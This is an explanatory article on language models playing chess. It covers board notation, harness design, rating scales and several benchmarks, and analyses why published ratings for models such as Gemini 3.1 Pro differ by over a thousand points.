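# Language models at chess and other games, and whether they can learn skills they lack

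## How a language model plays chess in text, and what is being asked

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are neural networks that learn to predict text. Most people use them as chatbots or coding assistants. Their makers did not design them for chess, but they can play it because chess games can be written as text, and a model can continue a written game by predicting the next move. For years they played badly. Models that wrote working code and solved competition mathematics attempted illegal moves and failed to beat opponents who moved at random. This mismatch has made chess a popular way to study the limits of what these models learn.

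A language model works on tokens, chunks of text a few characters long. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The model writes everything this way, including chess moves. The model's weights are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Training adjusts them to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, however many games the model loses.

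The context does change. This is the text the model can read while it answers: the question, the conversation so far, any notes, and whatever the model has just written. Reasoning models use it heavily. They are language models given further training to write long working before they answer, so that later tokens can build on earlier ones. The boundary between them and other language models is a bit loose. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) classified models by whether their developers advertise them as "reasoning" or "thinking", because companies disclose little about how they build them.

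The amount of chess in the training text is also partly guesswork. The Spectator, covering a chess tournament between leading models, noted that millions of games are available online and presumed that the models' training had included plenty of notation.

### One position, written two ways

Here is the start of a game as a move list:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. Nc3
```

Each number introduces a White move and then Black's reply. N stands for knight and B for bishop, and a bare square means a pawn move. Squares run from a1, in White's left-hand corner, to h8, diagonally opposite. White's fourth move put a knight on c3, and Black is to play. Such lists are usually stored in PGN (Portable Game Notation). Chess programs often use UCI notation, which gives only the start and end squares, so White's first move becomes e2e4.

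The same position in FEN, a one-line code for a complete chess position, looks like this:

```
r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/4P3/2N2N2/PPPP1PPP/R1BQK2R b KQkq - 1 4
```

Slashes separate the eight rows, from Black's side down to White's. Lowercase letters are black pieces, capitals are white ones, and a digit gives the number of consecutive empty squares. The fields after the board give the side to move (b for Black), the remaining castling rights (here all four), the target square for an en passant capture (a dash here, since there is none), the number of turns since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number.

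A legal move list determines exactly one position, as *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) explains, but many different games can reach the same position. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that FEN carries no history, while anyone who wants a middlegame position from a move list has to replay the moves. *ChessArena* (2025), a test in which models play each other, uses FEN for that reason.

This replaying is called state tracking, keeping a correct record of where every piece stands as the game goes on. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) introduces a benchmark of ten million games to test it. A network is given only the moves and has to work out the full position, including castling rights and clocks. Chess suits this test because nothing in the game is hidden or random, so any error in the reconstructed board comes from how the network handled the moves.

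A single board update is easy to write out. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) contains a worked exercise in which a white knight captures on e5. The written update includes the start and end squares, the capture and the new rows. A longer version first counts the pieces and goes through the board row by row. But a forty-move game needs eighty such updates, and one mistake can make every later position wrong.

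In the position above, Black's knight on c6 cannot legally move to d4, even though it is a knight's move away, because that would expose the black king on e8 to White's bishop on b5. To work this out from the move list, a model has to keep track of two changes on move three. The bishop arrived on b5, and the pawn that had shielded the king left d7. With FEN, the model doesn't have to remember earlier moves, but it does have to expand `ppp2ppp` to find that d7 is empty. It then has to line up four rows to find that b5, c6, d7 and e8 lie on one diagonal, because the string doesn't put those squares next to each other.

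### What an engine does instead

A chess engine, a program built only to play chess, has none of these difficulties. Stockfish, the engine that most of the research uses as its judge, stores the board as exact data, updates it after every move, and generates the legal moves from it. In the example there are 27, because the pin rules out five otherwise legal knight moves. The engine tries each legal move, the replies to it, and the replies to those, then scores the position at the end of each line. It works back from these scores to the first move, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. With 27 options a turn, four turns produce more than half a million lines, so much of engine design goes into skipping lines that cannot affect the result. Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine, uses a neural network to guide its choice of lines, but it also keeps an exact board and searches.

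A general-purpose language model has no built-in move generator or search routine. Its only record of the board is the text in its context and whatever the network computes internally. (Researchers have looked for such internal boards mostly in networks trained only on chess, which another section covers.) A reasoning model can write out something like a search, considering a move, then the reply, then its answer to the reply. It has to track the state of the board in each imagined position, and no routine checks the result.

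A chess engine can choose its move from the current board alone, since past moves matter only for a few drawing rules. But Kolasani and colleagues found that two reasoning models blundered much less often when they were also given a list of past moves. A blunder was a move that cut the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. With the list, blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6% for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model run at its low-effort setting, and from 9.1% to 3.5% for xAI's Grok 3 Mini. The list may help because it resembles the game records in the training text, though the experiment can't establish that. It covered only 30 games per setting, against an opponent that moved at random.

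### Getting the move out

A model only produces text, so something else has to move the pieces. The harness is the software around the model that supplies inputs, tools, memory and retries. A tool call is a request from the model for outside software to do something and return the result.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a set of 100 positions, each with one best move. The prompt gives the position as a FEN and asks for the best next move. The model can write up to a million tokens of working, then submits a four-character answer, such as b1c3, in a single tool call. A program compares the answer with the move that Stockfish picked.

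Playing a whole game requires more setup. In *LLM CHESS*, the model can call three tools on each turn: one shows the board in text characters, one lists the legal moves, and one plays a move and ends the turn. The model loses the game if it makes three failed attempts in a row or goes ten exchanges without making a move.

An illegal move is one that the rules forbid in the current position. There may be no such piece on the square the model named, something may block the piece's path, or the move may leave the king open to capture, as the knight's jump to d4 would. Kolasani and colleagues counted illegal moves separately from replies that their software could not read as an action. Unreadable replies made up 62% of all mistakes, and illegal moves made up 38%. A model can therefore lose many games for reasons that have little to do with chess. But formatting doesn't explain all the mistakes,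 since some models asked for the list of legal moves, received it, and then chose a move that was not on it.

Changing the harness can change a model's score a lot, even when the weights stay the same. Against the random mover, o4-mini scored 73.3% in the standard set-up. It scored 96.7% when the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the model only had to name a move. Removing the list of legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score from 63.3% to 36.7%. Error messages can also help the model, because the one for an illegal move includes the current position in FEN, even if the model was supposed to work from a different form of board.

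Epoch AI's benchmark had a less obvious version of the problem. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found that several configurations of Claude often used up their token budget without submitting a move. The second version of the benchmark, released in October 2026, shows a model how many tokens it has left, prompts it to continue if it stops early, and prompts it for an immediate answer when the budget runs out. A results table doesn't distinguish running out of tokens from choosing a bad move, so a chess score means little without a description of the harness.

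### What a rating means

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and a gap between two ratings predicts a result. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player rated 1200 against one rated 1000. Here *d* is 200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should collect about 76 points, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The official conversion table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, also gives 0.76 for that gap. At 400 points the two part slightly, 0.91 by the formula and 0.92 in the table, because the table rests on a different bell-shaped curve.

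To rate a model, researchers have it play engines of known rating, then find the rating at which the formula's expected total score equals the model's actual total. Kolasani and colleagues did this with Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill, and added 35 points because their models always played Black, a slight disadvantage. They estimated a rating of 758 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025 that several generations have since replaced.

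That figure doesn't fit the game results as well as it seems to. Before the 35-point correction, it implies that o3 should score about 94% against the weakest setting, rated 250, and 46% against the one rated 750. It scored 82% and 72%. Samples of about 33 games are noisy, but o3's score barely fell when its opponent's rating rose by 500 points, which suggests that o3 was failing to finish off weak opponents for reasons other than how well they played. A single rating treats strength as one quantity, which may be less accurate for a language model than for a person.

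The formula also uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone in a group would leave every prediction the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. On the *LLM CHESS* scale, the random mover is rated −122. A rating is meaningful only within the pool of players it was calculated from, and *Chess rating systems*, an explainer from the large chess website Lichess, warns against comparing numbers across sites. FIDE uses Elo, while Chess.com and Lichess use two versions of a later system called Glicko, and their players differ as well. Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, the average on Chess.com is about 611, and FIDE lists nobody below 1400. So o3's 758 is a bit above average on Chess.com and has no FIDE equivalent. Even the Chess.com comparison rests on the engine makers' estimate of how their skill levels match that site's ratings.

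### The three questions

Chess alone is weak evidence of how general a model's skill is. Strong play could come from reasoning that would carry over to an unfamiliar game, or from the quantity of chess in the training text. Weak play could reflect poor planning, or the model may only have lost track of a piece. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review from early this year, described AI capabilities as "jagged", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* relays the example of models that excel at complex work yet fail at counting objects. Kolasani and colleagues found that models' chess ratings rose with their scores on a programming benchmark (correlation 0.69), but the comparison included so few models that the result could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Unfamiliar boards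 and other games are better tests of whether the skill is general.

A model's in-advance confidence is its estimate, before it tries a task, of the chance that it will succeed. We can use these estimates to test whether the model can predict which tasks it will fail. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 puzzles and gives a 60% estimate before every one. Its average estimate matches its success rate, but the estimates are useless for deciding which puzzles to skip because they are all the same. The model lacks discriminatory power, which means having higher confidence on the tasks it can do than on the ones it can't.

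Another question is whether a language model can acquire a skill it lacks without people arranging it. People can arrange it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data or tasks, or by using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In both cases, someone has usually decided in advance what the model should get better at.

Without that person, the model has to complete four steps itself. If it keeps trying to move pinned knights, it first has to identify pins as the problem, rather than, say, the format of its answers. It then has to choose what to practise, since another hundred full games might contain only a few pins. Next it needs reliable feedback. This is unusually easy to get for legality in chess, because a short program can check whether any move is legal. Judging whether a legal move is good takes an engine or a great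 many games, and the model's own evaluation is a poor substitute if it is the source of the error. Last, the model has to keep the improvement. A note in the context lasts only as long as the harness keeps supplying it, and changing the weights requires training, which can damage other skills.

Later sections examine these four steps separately, because success at one is easy to mistake for success at all of them. For example, when researchers fine-tune a model on chess games and its play improves, the model has retained something, but the researchers found the gap, picked the exercises and supplied the answers.

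## Whole games: tournaments, engine matches and ratings

To play a full game, a model must make thirty or forty legal moves in a row and usually deliver a checkmate at the end. Most models could not do this in 2025. In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 games console. ChatGPT lost at the beginner level and, by his account, kept losing track of where the pieces were. This was one informal game, but larger tests that year found many similar failures.

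Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, held a chess tournament for general-purpose models in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won and xAI's Grok came second. Chessdom, a chess news site, put their estimated human ratings at 1686 and 1395. The Spectator reported that almost all the games opened with the Sicilian Defence. The early moves often made sense, and the serious errors came later. The models may have reproduced openings from their training text and then reached unfamiliar positions. Errors in tracking the board would produce much the same pattern, because they build up as a game goes on.

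*ChessArena* suggests a lower level for models of the same generation. It ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human players rated about 1100, and some lost to a player that moved at random. o3 was among the models that failed to beat Maia-1100, although its estimated rating from another event was 1686. Disagreements this large appear throughout the literature on full games, including the 2026 results.

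### LLM CHESS: a random mover, then an engine

*LLM CHESS* is the largest published comparison. The previous section described its tools and its rules for failed replies. Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that played random legal moves. A draw counted as half a win, and a game with no result after 100 moves per side was a draw, so a model that drew every game would score 50%.

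Forty-four models scored above zero. Another 35 lost every game, always because they gave too many invalid replies or used up their ten exchanges without moving.

Of the 44 models, the 15 reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the random mover never checkmated any of them. The other 29, ordinary chat models, won 0.7%. In early simulations for the same project, a random mover playing White beat another random mover in 10.5% of games, so the chat models won less often than a random mover did.

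On average, these models lost 71.9% of their games by giving invalid replies. Those that could keep to the format mostly drew. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o drew 27 of its 30 games, which lasted an average of 195 single moves out of a possible 200. It could make legal moves for a hundred turns against an opponent with no plan, but it almost never delivered checkmate. By contrast, o3 at its medium reasoning setting won all 30 games, in about 20 moves each.

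Some reasoning models were much better at chess than their scores suggest. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games because of invalid replies. Kolasani and colleagues then had R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini each propose a reply, and a GPT-4.1 model combined the proposals into a final one. R1's score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in R1's place, the score rose from 41.9% to 78.9%. Every game played this way reached a natural end. The GPT-4.1 models rarely win on their own, so most of the improvement probably came from delivering R1's and Gemini's moves in a readable form.

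Reasoning for longer also helped. In larger samples against the random-move opponent, o4-mini scored 70.9% at low effort, 84.3% at medium and 96.1% at high. Its output rose from about 680 to about 5,700 tokens a move, and the cost of a game rose from $0.53 to $2.71.

The researchers also tested two models at low effort, changing one part of the set-up at a time. Each score is a percentage from 30 games against the random mover.

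| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (model asks for board and legal moves) | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn with plain letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board as FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board as FEN, no legal-move list | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |
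| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |

The standard board uses Unicode chess symbols. Replacing it with a FEN string raised o4-mini's score by 22 points and left Grok 3 Mini's almost unchanged. Both formats show the same position, but only FEN records castling and en passant details.

The run without the legal-move list also switched the board from a drawing to FEN, because the drawing doesn't carry enough information to work out every legal move. Compared with the other FEN run, o4-mini scored about 8 percentage points lower without the list, and Grok 3 Mini about 27 lower. With 30 games in each cell, o4-mini's drop could be luck, but Grok 3 Mini's is too large for that. The main text of the paper describes o4-mini as doing better without the list, 86.7% against 73.3%, but the 73.3% comes from the standard set-up, which uses the drawing.

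### What the engine matches measured

The best models went on to play Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable strength. The rating of 758 for o3 comes from these games and is for o3 at low effort, which scored 3% (one point from 33 games) against level 10, rated 1375. Grok 3 Mini at high effort scored 51.5% against the weakest level, rated 250, and 25.0% against level 5, rated 750. At low effort, o3-mini scored only 10.6% against the weakest level.

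The paper's formula gives o3's rating a statistical margin of about 65 points either way, but the choice of opponents affects the rating much more. If we calculate a rating from each opponent level separately, before correcting for playing Black, o3 with the same settings rates about 511 against the weakest level, 913 against level 5 and 771 against level 10.

Timeouts are one possible cause. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to return any answer within ten minutes, more often at higher effort. Kolasani and colleagues dropped such games from the random-mover results but counted them as losses against Dragon, reasoning that a player who doesn't move in time should lose. That rule is reasonable for a chess match, but it means the rating partly measures how reliably a company's servers return long answers.

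Token limits can decide games between stronger models too. *LLMs and path autonomy* describes two games between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort with a cap of 128,000 tokens per move. GPT-5.5 won the first in 39 moves, using on average at least 50% more tokens than its opponent, and lost the second because it ran out of tokens.

The random mover is now too weak an opponent to separate the best models. A perfect score is consistent with any sufficiently high rating, so a model that has won all its rated games gets no rating, according to the notes that Kolasani and colleagues keep with their public leaderboard.

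### How small error rates spoil long games

Illegal moves are the other steady source of lost games, and a legality rate that looks excellent for single moves looks much worse over a game. Suppose each move is legal with probability *p*, independently of the others. Over *n* moves,

chance of at least one illegal move = 1 − pⁿ

With *p* at 0.99 and 40 moves, pⁿ is 0.669, so about 33% of games contain an illegal move. At 99.5% legality the figure is 18%, at 99.7% it is 11%, and at 99.9% it is 4%. A model that can't finish its games also has more chances to make an illegal move. GPT-4o made about 97 moves in each of its drawn-out games against the random mover, and at 99% legality 62% of games that long would contain an illegal move.

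The formula simplifies by treating illegal moves as independent. They probably cluster in unusual positions, so more games would have no illegal moves than the formula predicts for the same average rate.

The consequence of an illegal move depends on the harness. If one illegal move forfeits the game, a model with 99% legality forfeits a third of its games. If the model gets one retry, and the retry is as reliable as any other move, its chance of forfeiting is 1 in 10,000 per turn, or 0.4% per game. But a model that has lost track of where a bishop is will likely make the same mistake on the retry. If half of all retries fail, the model forfeits 18% of its games. A benchmark's retry rule can therefore affect results more than a large difference in legality between two models.

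### Four ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro

The ratings published in 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model that Google released in February, are hard to reconcile. *ChessBench* (2026) gives it 1149. In April, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) reported that it led the AI Chess Leaderboard with 1869. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard unconnected to ChessBench, it has 2178 at high reasoning effort. In October, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gave it 2201.

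The lowest and highest ratings are supposed to describe the same player, but they differ by 1,052 points. If both were on one scale, a player with the lowest rating would score about one point in 430 games against one with the highest.

Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton tested the general-purpose models as a comparison for QUEEN, their own chess model, which a later section covers. They ran the models at high reasoning effort against eight engine set-ups rated from 1978 to 2865 on the Lichess scale. Some of these opponents were copies of Stockfish limited to examining a few positions per move, with the weakest limited to ten. Each model played four games against each opponent, two as White and two as Black, from two fixed openings. Each model played only 32 games in total because games with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 each. The prompt gave the current and earlier positions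 as FEN strings but did not list the legal moves.

GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2071 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 1822. For comparison, the median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730, and the median FIDE Master, a lower title, has 2470. By the standard formula, Gemini, rated 2201, should score about 18% against the median FIDE Master.

A rating of 2201 against those eight opponents corresponds to roughly 10 points out of 32, nearly all from the three weakest engines, and Sol's 2071 corresponds to about 7.5. The 95% margin of error on each rating is about 175 rating points, so the order of Gemini and Sol could easily be due to chance. Luna's lower rank is less likely to be, at least relative to Gemini.

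Separate measurements of move quality fit these ratings fairly well. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the models 1,000 positions from human games and counted a move as a mistake if it cut the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. Gemini avoided a mistake in 89.0% of positions, Sol in 86.8% and Luna in 73.6%. Over a 40-move game, that would be about four or five mistakes for Gemini and ten or eleven for Luna. The models also had to write out the line of play they expected to follow. Only 63.0% of Gemini's lines and 61.5% of Sol's contained no mistake by either side, so the first move was considerably more reliable than the reasoning meant to support it.

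Accuracy figures, like ratings, don't transfer well between tests. In *LLM CHESS*, o4-mini at medium effort played against an opponent that moved at random, and it lost 10 or more percentage points of winning chances on 9.3% of its moves. That is slightly lower than Gemini's 11%, but in most games against a random mover, one side is soon so far ahead that a poor move hardly changes the expected result.

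### The ChessBench figures

The ChessBench numbers need more caution than the rest because they come second-hand, from a summary that a Claude chatbot wrote in July 2026. The chatbot's user had already concluded that language models lack a proper internal model of the board, and pressed the chatbot when it disagreed. The summary gives scores but not the opponents, the prompt, the number of games or the retry rule.

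Besides the rating, it gives each model a coherence score, which is the share of moves that were legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.810. Since neither share can exceed 1, at most 19% of Gemini's games contained an illegal move. If games last 40 moves and errors are independent, about 99.5% of its moves were legal. The Lichess Classical leaderboard lists 99.7% for the same model. The two tests give roughly the same rate of illegal moves for Gemini, but their ratings differ by a thousand points.

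The chatbot's own numbers only weakly support its argument that illegal moves cause the low ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has the best coherence score, 0.915, but its rating is only 1029, 120 points below Gemini's. Gemini leads in move accuracy, at 0.740, so move quality must account for part of the ranking. The summary says the best model forfeits up to 8.5% of its games, but that figure is for GPT-5.4. For Gemini, which has the highest rating, the maximum is 19%. The definition of coherence also doesn't establish that an illegal move forfeits the game.

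In *ChessBench*, giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. An improvement is believable, given what happened to Grok 3 Mini when it lost its list, but the size of this one is odd. At 8%, a model would get through its first three moves about once in 2,000 attempts, while Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, has a coherence score of 0.764 in the same summary. The summary doesn't identify the version of Opus or its settings, so an early version or a run without written reasoning might be responsible. Poor board tracking can't explain the 27% of moves that were still illegal with the list, because any move copied from it would have been legal. Some of these may be replies in the wrong format, the largest category of mistakes in Kolasani and colleagues' logs. Until someone confirms the original data, the result is weak evidence about what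 Opus knows.

### Where a thousand points could come from

| | *ChessBench* | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating | 1149 | 2178 | 2201 |
| Scale | Not given in the summary | Lichess Classical | Lichess, with human blitz ratings for comparison |
| Opponents | Not given | Maia networks, the engine Eubos, a random mover, other language models | Eight engine set-ups, 1978 to 2865 |
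| Gemini's games | Not given | 18 | 32 |
| Reasoning effort | Not given | High | High |
| Legal-move list | Tested for Claude Opus; otherwise not given | No | No |
| After an illegal move | Not given | One retry, then forfeit | No rule in the account of the matches |

Sampling error can't explain the 1,052-point gap. The Princeton figure has a margin of error of about 175 points, far smaller than the gap, and the Lichess Classical leaderboard gives an interval of 1973 to 2384 from different games. Legal-move lists can't explain the high Princeton figure either, because that study didn't supply any.

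The rating scale could explain some of the gap, since the same player can have very different ratings on different sites. The difference between scales seems to be smaller among strong players. The Lichess Classical leaderboard, for example, converts Gemini's 2178 into a FIDE rating of about 2040. The chatbot compared ChessBench's ratings with FIDE's while admitting that they might not be interchangeable, and without the real scale nobody can calculate how much of the gap it explains.

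Reasoning effort could account for several hundred rating points. In the Dragon matches, moving from low to high effort raised o4-mini's score against the weakest level from 30.3% to 61.1%, equivalent to about 220 points. For o3-mini, the gain was about 500 points. If ChessBench ran Gemini at a low setting, that would explain much of the difference.

Opponents and forfeits together could account for all of it. A player that scored 12.7 out of 32 against the eight Princeton engines would have a rating of about 2310. If it forfeited 19% of its games at random, the highest rate consistent with Gemini's coherence score in ChessBench, its total would drop to 10.3 and its rating to about 2200. The drop is only 110 points because the player would have lost many of the forfeited games anyway.

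If the same player, with the same fault, faces opponents rated 900, it wins practically every game it completes and forfeits the rest, scoring 81%. The formula then gives a rating of 900 + 252, or 1152. So the same player can be rated near 2200 in one test and near 1150 in the other.

The opponent rating of 900 is an assumption, chosen because it makes the numbers agree. If ChessBench used opponents rated 2000 instead, forfeits would lower Gemini's rating far less, and something else would have to explain most of the gap. GPT-5.4 also ranks only fourth despite making the fewest illegal moves, when it should be close to the top if forfeits were the main thing holding ratings down. A mixture of low effort, a different scale and weak opponents seems more likely than any one of them alone, but the published details don't show how much each contributes.

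The Lichess Classical leaderboard is the best check on the Princeton result, since it reached almost the same figure with different opponents and an explicit retry rule. Its top ratings may be a bit high. Eubos, a conventional engine with a fixed reference rating of 2357, has 63 wins, one draw and no losses in its listed games, whereas a player rated 2178 should score about 26% against it. Perhaps few of the strongest models have played Eubos, or perhaps they are weaker than their ratings suggest. None of these numbers comes from games against people, who could learn how a model tends to play and aim for positions it handles badly.

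The sources agree much more on how the models rank than on their exact ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro led ChessBench's ratings and the AI Chess Leaderboard, and it had the highest rating of the general-purpose models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested. Newer Google models now share the top of the Lichess Classical leaderboard with it. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, has a rating of 2243 at medium effort, and 99.8% of its moves are legal. That rating comes from only 13 games and has an interval of 2038 to 2449, so it isn't good evidence of an improvement on Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2178. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon has a lower rating than at medium, with an even wider interval. It is clearly cheaper, though, at about $0.35 a game at medium effort, against $3.95 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort.

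## Single positions: puzzles, rule questions and unfamiliar boards

A lost game doesn't show which of a model's abilities failed. The model may not have learned a rule, may have lost track of a piece, or may have looked one move ahead when it needed to look three. Researchers can test these abilities more or less separately by using single positions.

A single position can test several skills. In the earlier example, White's bishop pins Black's knight on c6. Asking for that knight's legal moves tests knowledge of the rules, since it has none. Giving the model only the moves played and asking for the resulting board tests state tracking. Asking for Black's best move tests calculation, or working through moves and the replies to them. Asking who stands better, and by how much, tests judgement. But this is a standard opening position, so a model could name a good move from memory. Researchers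 estimate how much recall contributes by comparing models' results on positions like this one with their results on positions that nobody has played.

Calculation can never be fully separated from state tracking. To calculate a line of play, a model has to work out what the board would look like after each imagined move, which involves a good deal of state tracking.

### New puzzles with one right move

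Epoch AI's 100 puzzles mainly test calculation. A program makes each puzzle by playing six random moves for each side and then letting Stockfish, set to a random strength, finish the game. Full-strength Stockfish then searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards positions where that move takes an undefended piece or uses a less valuable piece to take a more valuable one, because these moves are usually obvious. About five games yield one usable puzzle. The positions appear in no other source, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers when the benchmark was new.

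Only an exact match counts. The second-best move and an illegal move both score zero, so the score can't distinguish a model that misreads the board from one that reads it well but calculates badly. Choosing at random among 30 legal moves would score about 3%.

When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best frontier model scored less than 40%. For version 2, released on 14 October 2026, Epoch AI re-ran every model it could. A program now checks the submitted moves instead of a language model. The scores were broadly similar, so the earlier trouble with unsubmitted answers probably hadn't distorted the overall results much. Epoch AI no longer shows the old scores because the two versions aren't exactly comparable.

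Five people also tried 20 puzzles each, without an engine. Players rated 2400 and 2035 by the US Chess Federation each solved 15, or 75%. A 2265 player solved 10. A 1700 player solved 9 of 19 after accidentally seeing the engine's answer to the remaining one, and a player rated 2000 on Chess.com solved 8. The 2400 player took two minutes per puzzle on average, and the two lowest scorers took almost seven.

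Twenty puzzles are too few to measure anyone's ability closely. For a success rate *p* on *n* puzzles, the usual approximate 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 15 out of 20, *p* is 0.75 and the margin is 19 percentage points. This shortcut is unreliable for small samples. An exact calculation gives a range of 51% to 91% for 15 out of 20, and 19% to 64% for 8 out of 20. These ranges overlap, so even the highest and lowest human scores could come from players of the same ability. A model that solves 40 of the 100 puzzles has a range of about 30% to 50%.

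The five players together solved 57 of 99, or 58%, well above the score of the best model of December 2025. The real gap may be a bit larger, since models score 5.4 points lower on the sampled puzzles than on the full set. The players' scores didn't follow their ratings, so converting a model's puzzle score into a human rating would be a mistake.

### Rules, patterns and judgement

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) covers more of the game, with 3,500 questions in five categories. Every question gives a position as a FEN.

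| Category | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List pieces or legal moves, find checks, update a board |
| Motifs | 600 | Find patterns such as pins, forks and double checks |
| Short tactics | 900 | Give the first move of a short puzzle |
| Position judgement | 500 | Pick Stockfish's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Pick the human comment that fits a move |

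They tested 15 models available in 2025, some both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 23 runs. Only four runs scored above 50%. GPT-5 with reasoning did best, at 79.3%, but it scored only 44.0% without reasoning. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 39.6% to 56.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 41.7% to 51.8%.

GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on the structural questions. Three hundred of these test state tracking by giving a middlegame position and up to 15 further moves, then asking for the exact FEN at the end. A 97% score means about 33 errors in the whole category, so even if all of them were in state tracking, GPT-5 got at least about 89% of those boards completely right. It could follow a short stretch of play when it could write out its reasoning. A full game is much longer, though, and these questions supply a correct board to start from.

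Short tactics were the hardest category for most models, with an average score of 17.4%. GPT-5's overall score implies that it got at least 55% on tactics, even if it had perfect scores on motifs and comments. Its weak category was judgement, where it scored 40% and guessing would give 20%.

The judgement score is hard to interpret. The options are two pawns apart, and an answer that is one option off counts the same as one that has the wrong side winning. Nobody tested people on the questions, so we don't know what a good club player would score.

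### Two errors up close

Wen and colleagues sorted GPT-5's wrong answers into four common types: misreading the board, making mistakes about legality, choosing badly after good analysis, and wrongly concluding that no answer exists.

One question asks for skewers, where a piece attacks a valuable enemy piece that has a less valuable one behind it. The FEN gives the board's sixth row as `p2bp1Np`. Digits count empty squares, so the 1 means f6 is empty and the white knight is on g6. GPT-5 put the knight on f6, as if it had skipped the 1. It then found a skewer along the f-file, which would have been correct if the knight had been there. The real skewer ran diagonally through g6.

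The other example comes from this position, with Black to move:

```
3r1q1k/p2nNpp1/1p2p2p/8/nPP4Q/P4N2/5PPP/3R2K1 b - - 3 24
```

White's queen on h4 protects the knight on e7 along the diagonal through g5 and f6. Black's best move is to put the d7 knight on f6, which blocks that protection. GPT-5 listed every piece correctly and considered this move, but rejected it. In its calculation, White would exchange rooks on d8, move the e7 knight away with check and then take Black's queen on d8. But Black's knight on f6 would block White's queen from reaching d8. GPT-5 had failed to update the knight's position in its calculation.

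To test how much misreading the position lowers scores, Wen and colleagues added a plain list of pieces and their squares to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. Up to three percentage points of each gain could come from the 100 questions that ask for exactly this list, but the rest suggests that trouble reading the FEN had lowered both scores. Both models were weak, and the list would probably be much less help to a model that already gets 97% of the structural questions right.

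### Legal moves, good moves and the same boards from memory

*ChessArena* includes three tests that separate these abilities further. In the first, models answer 200 questions by identifying the piece on a given square and listing all its legal moves. Some questions name an empty square or a piece of the wrong colour, so the correct answer is that there are no moves. In the second, models choose a move in each of 1,000 positions and are scored on how often it is legal and how often it is among Stockfish's top three. A "blindfold" version uses the same positions but replaces the FEN with the game so far as a conversation, 47 turns long on average. In the third, models solve 1,008 puzzles from Lichess, and a single wrong move anywhere in the solution counts as failure.

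The table gives percentages for runs without a list of legal moves. Precision is the share of a model's listed moves that were legal. The first four models are reasoning models.

| Player | Precision on one piece's moves | Chosen move legal, FEN given | Chosen move legal, blindfold | Top-three move, FEN given | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 86.9 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.5 | 85.5 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 14.0 |
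| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.9 | 90.7 | 43.6 | 36.0 | under 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 | under 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 71.6 | 72.7 | 29.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.6 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 18.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.7 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 17.0 | 9.1 |
| Maia-1100 | – | 100 | – | 78.3 | 74.6 |
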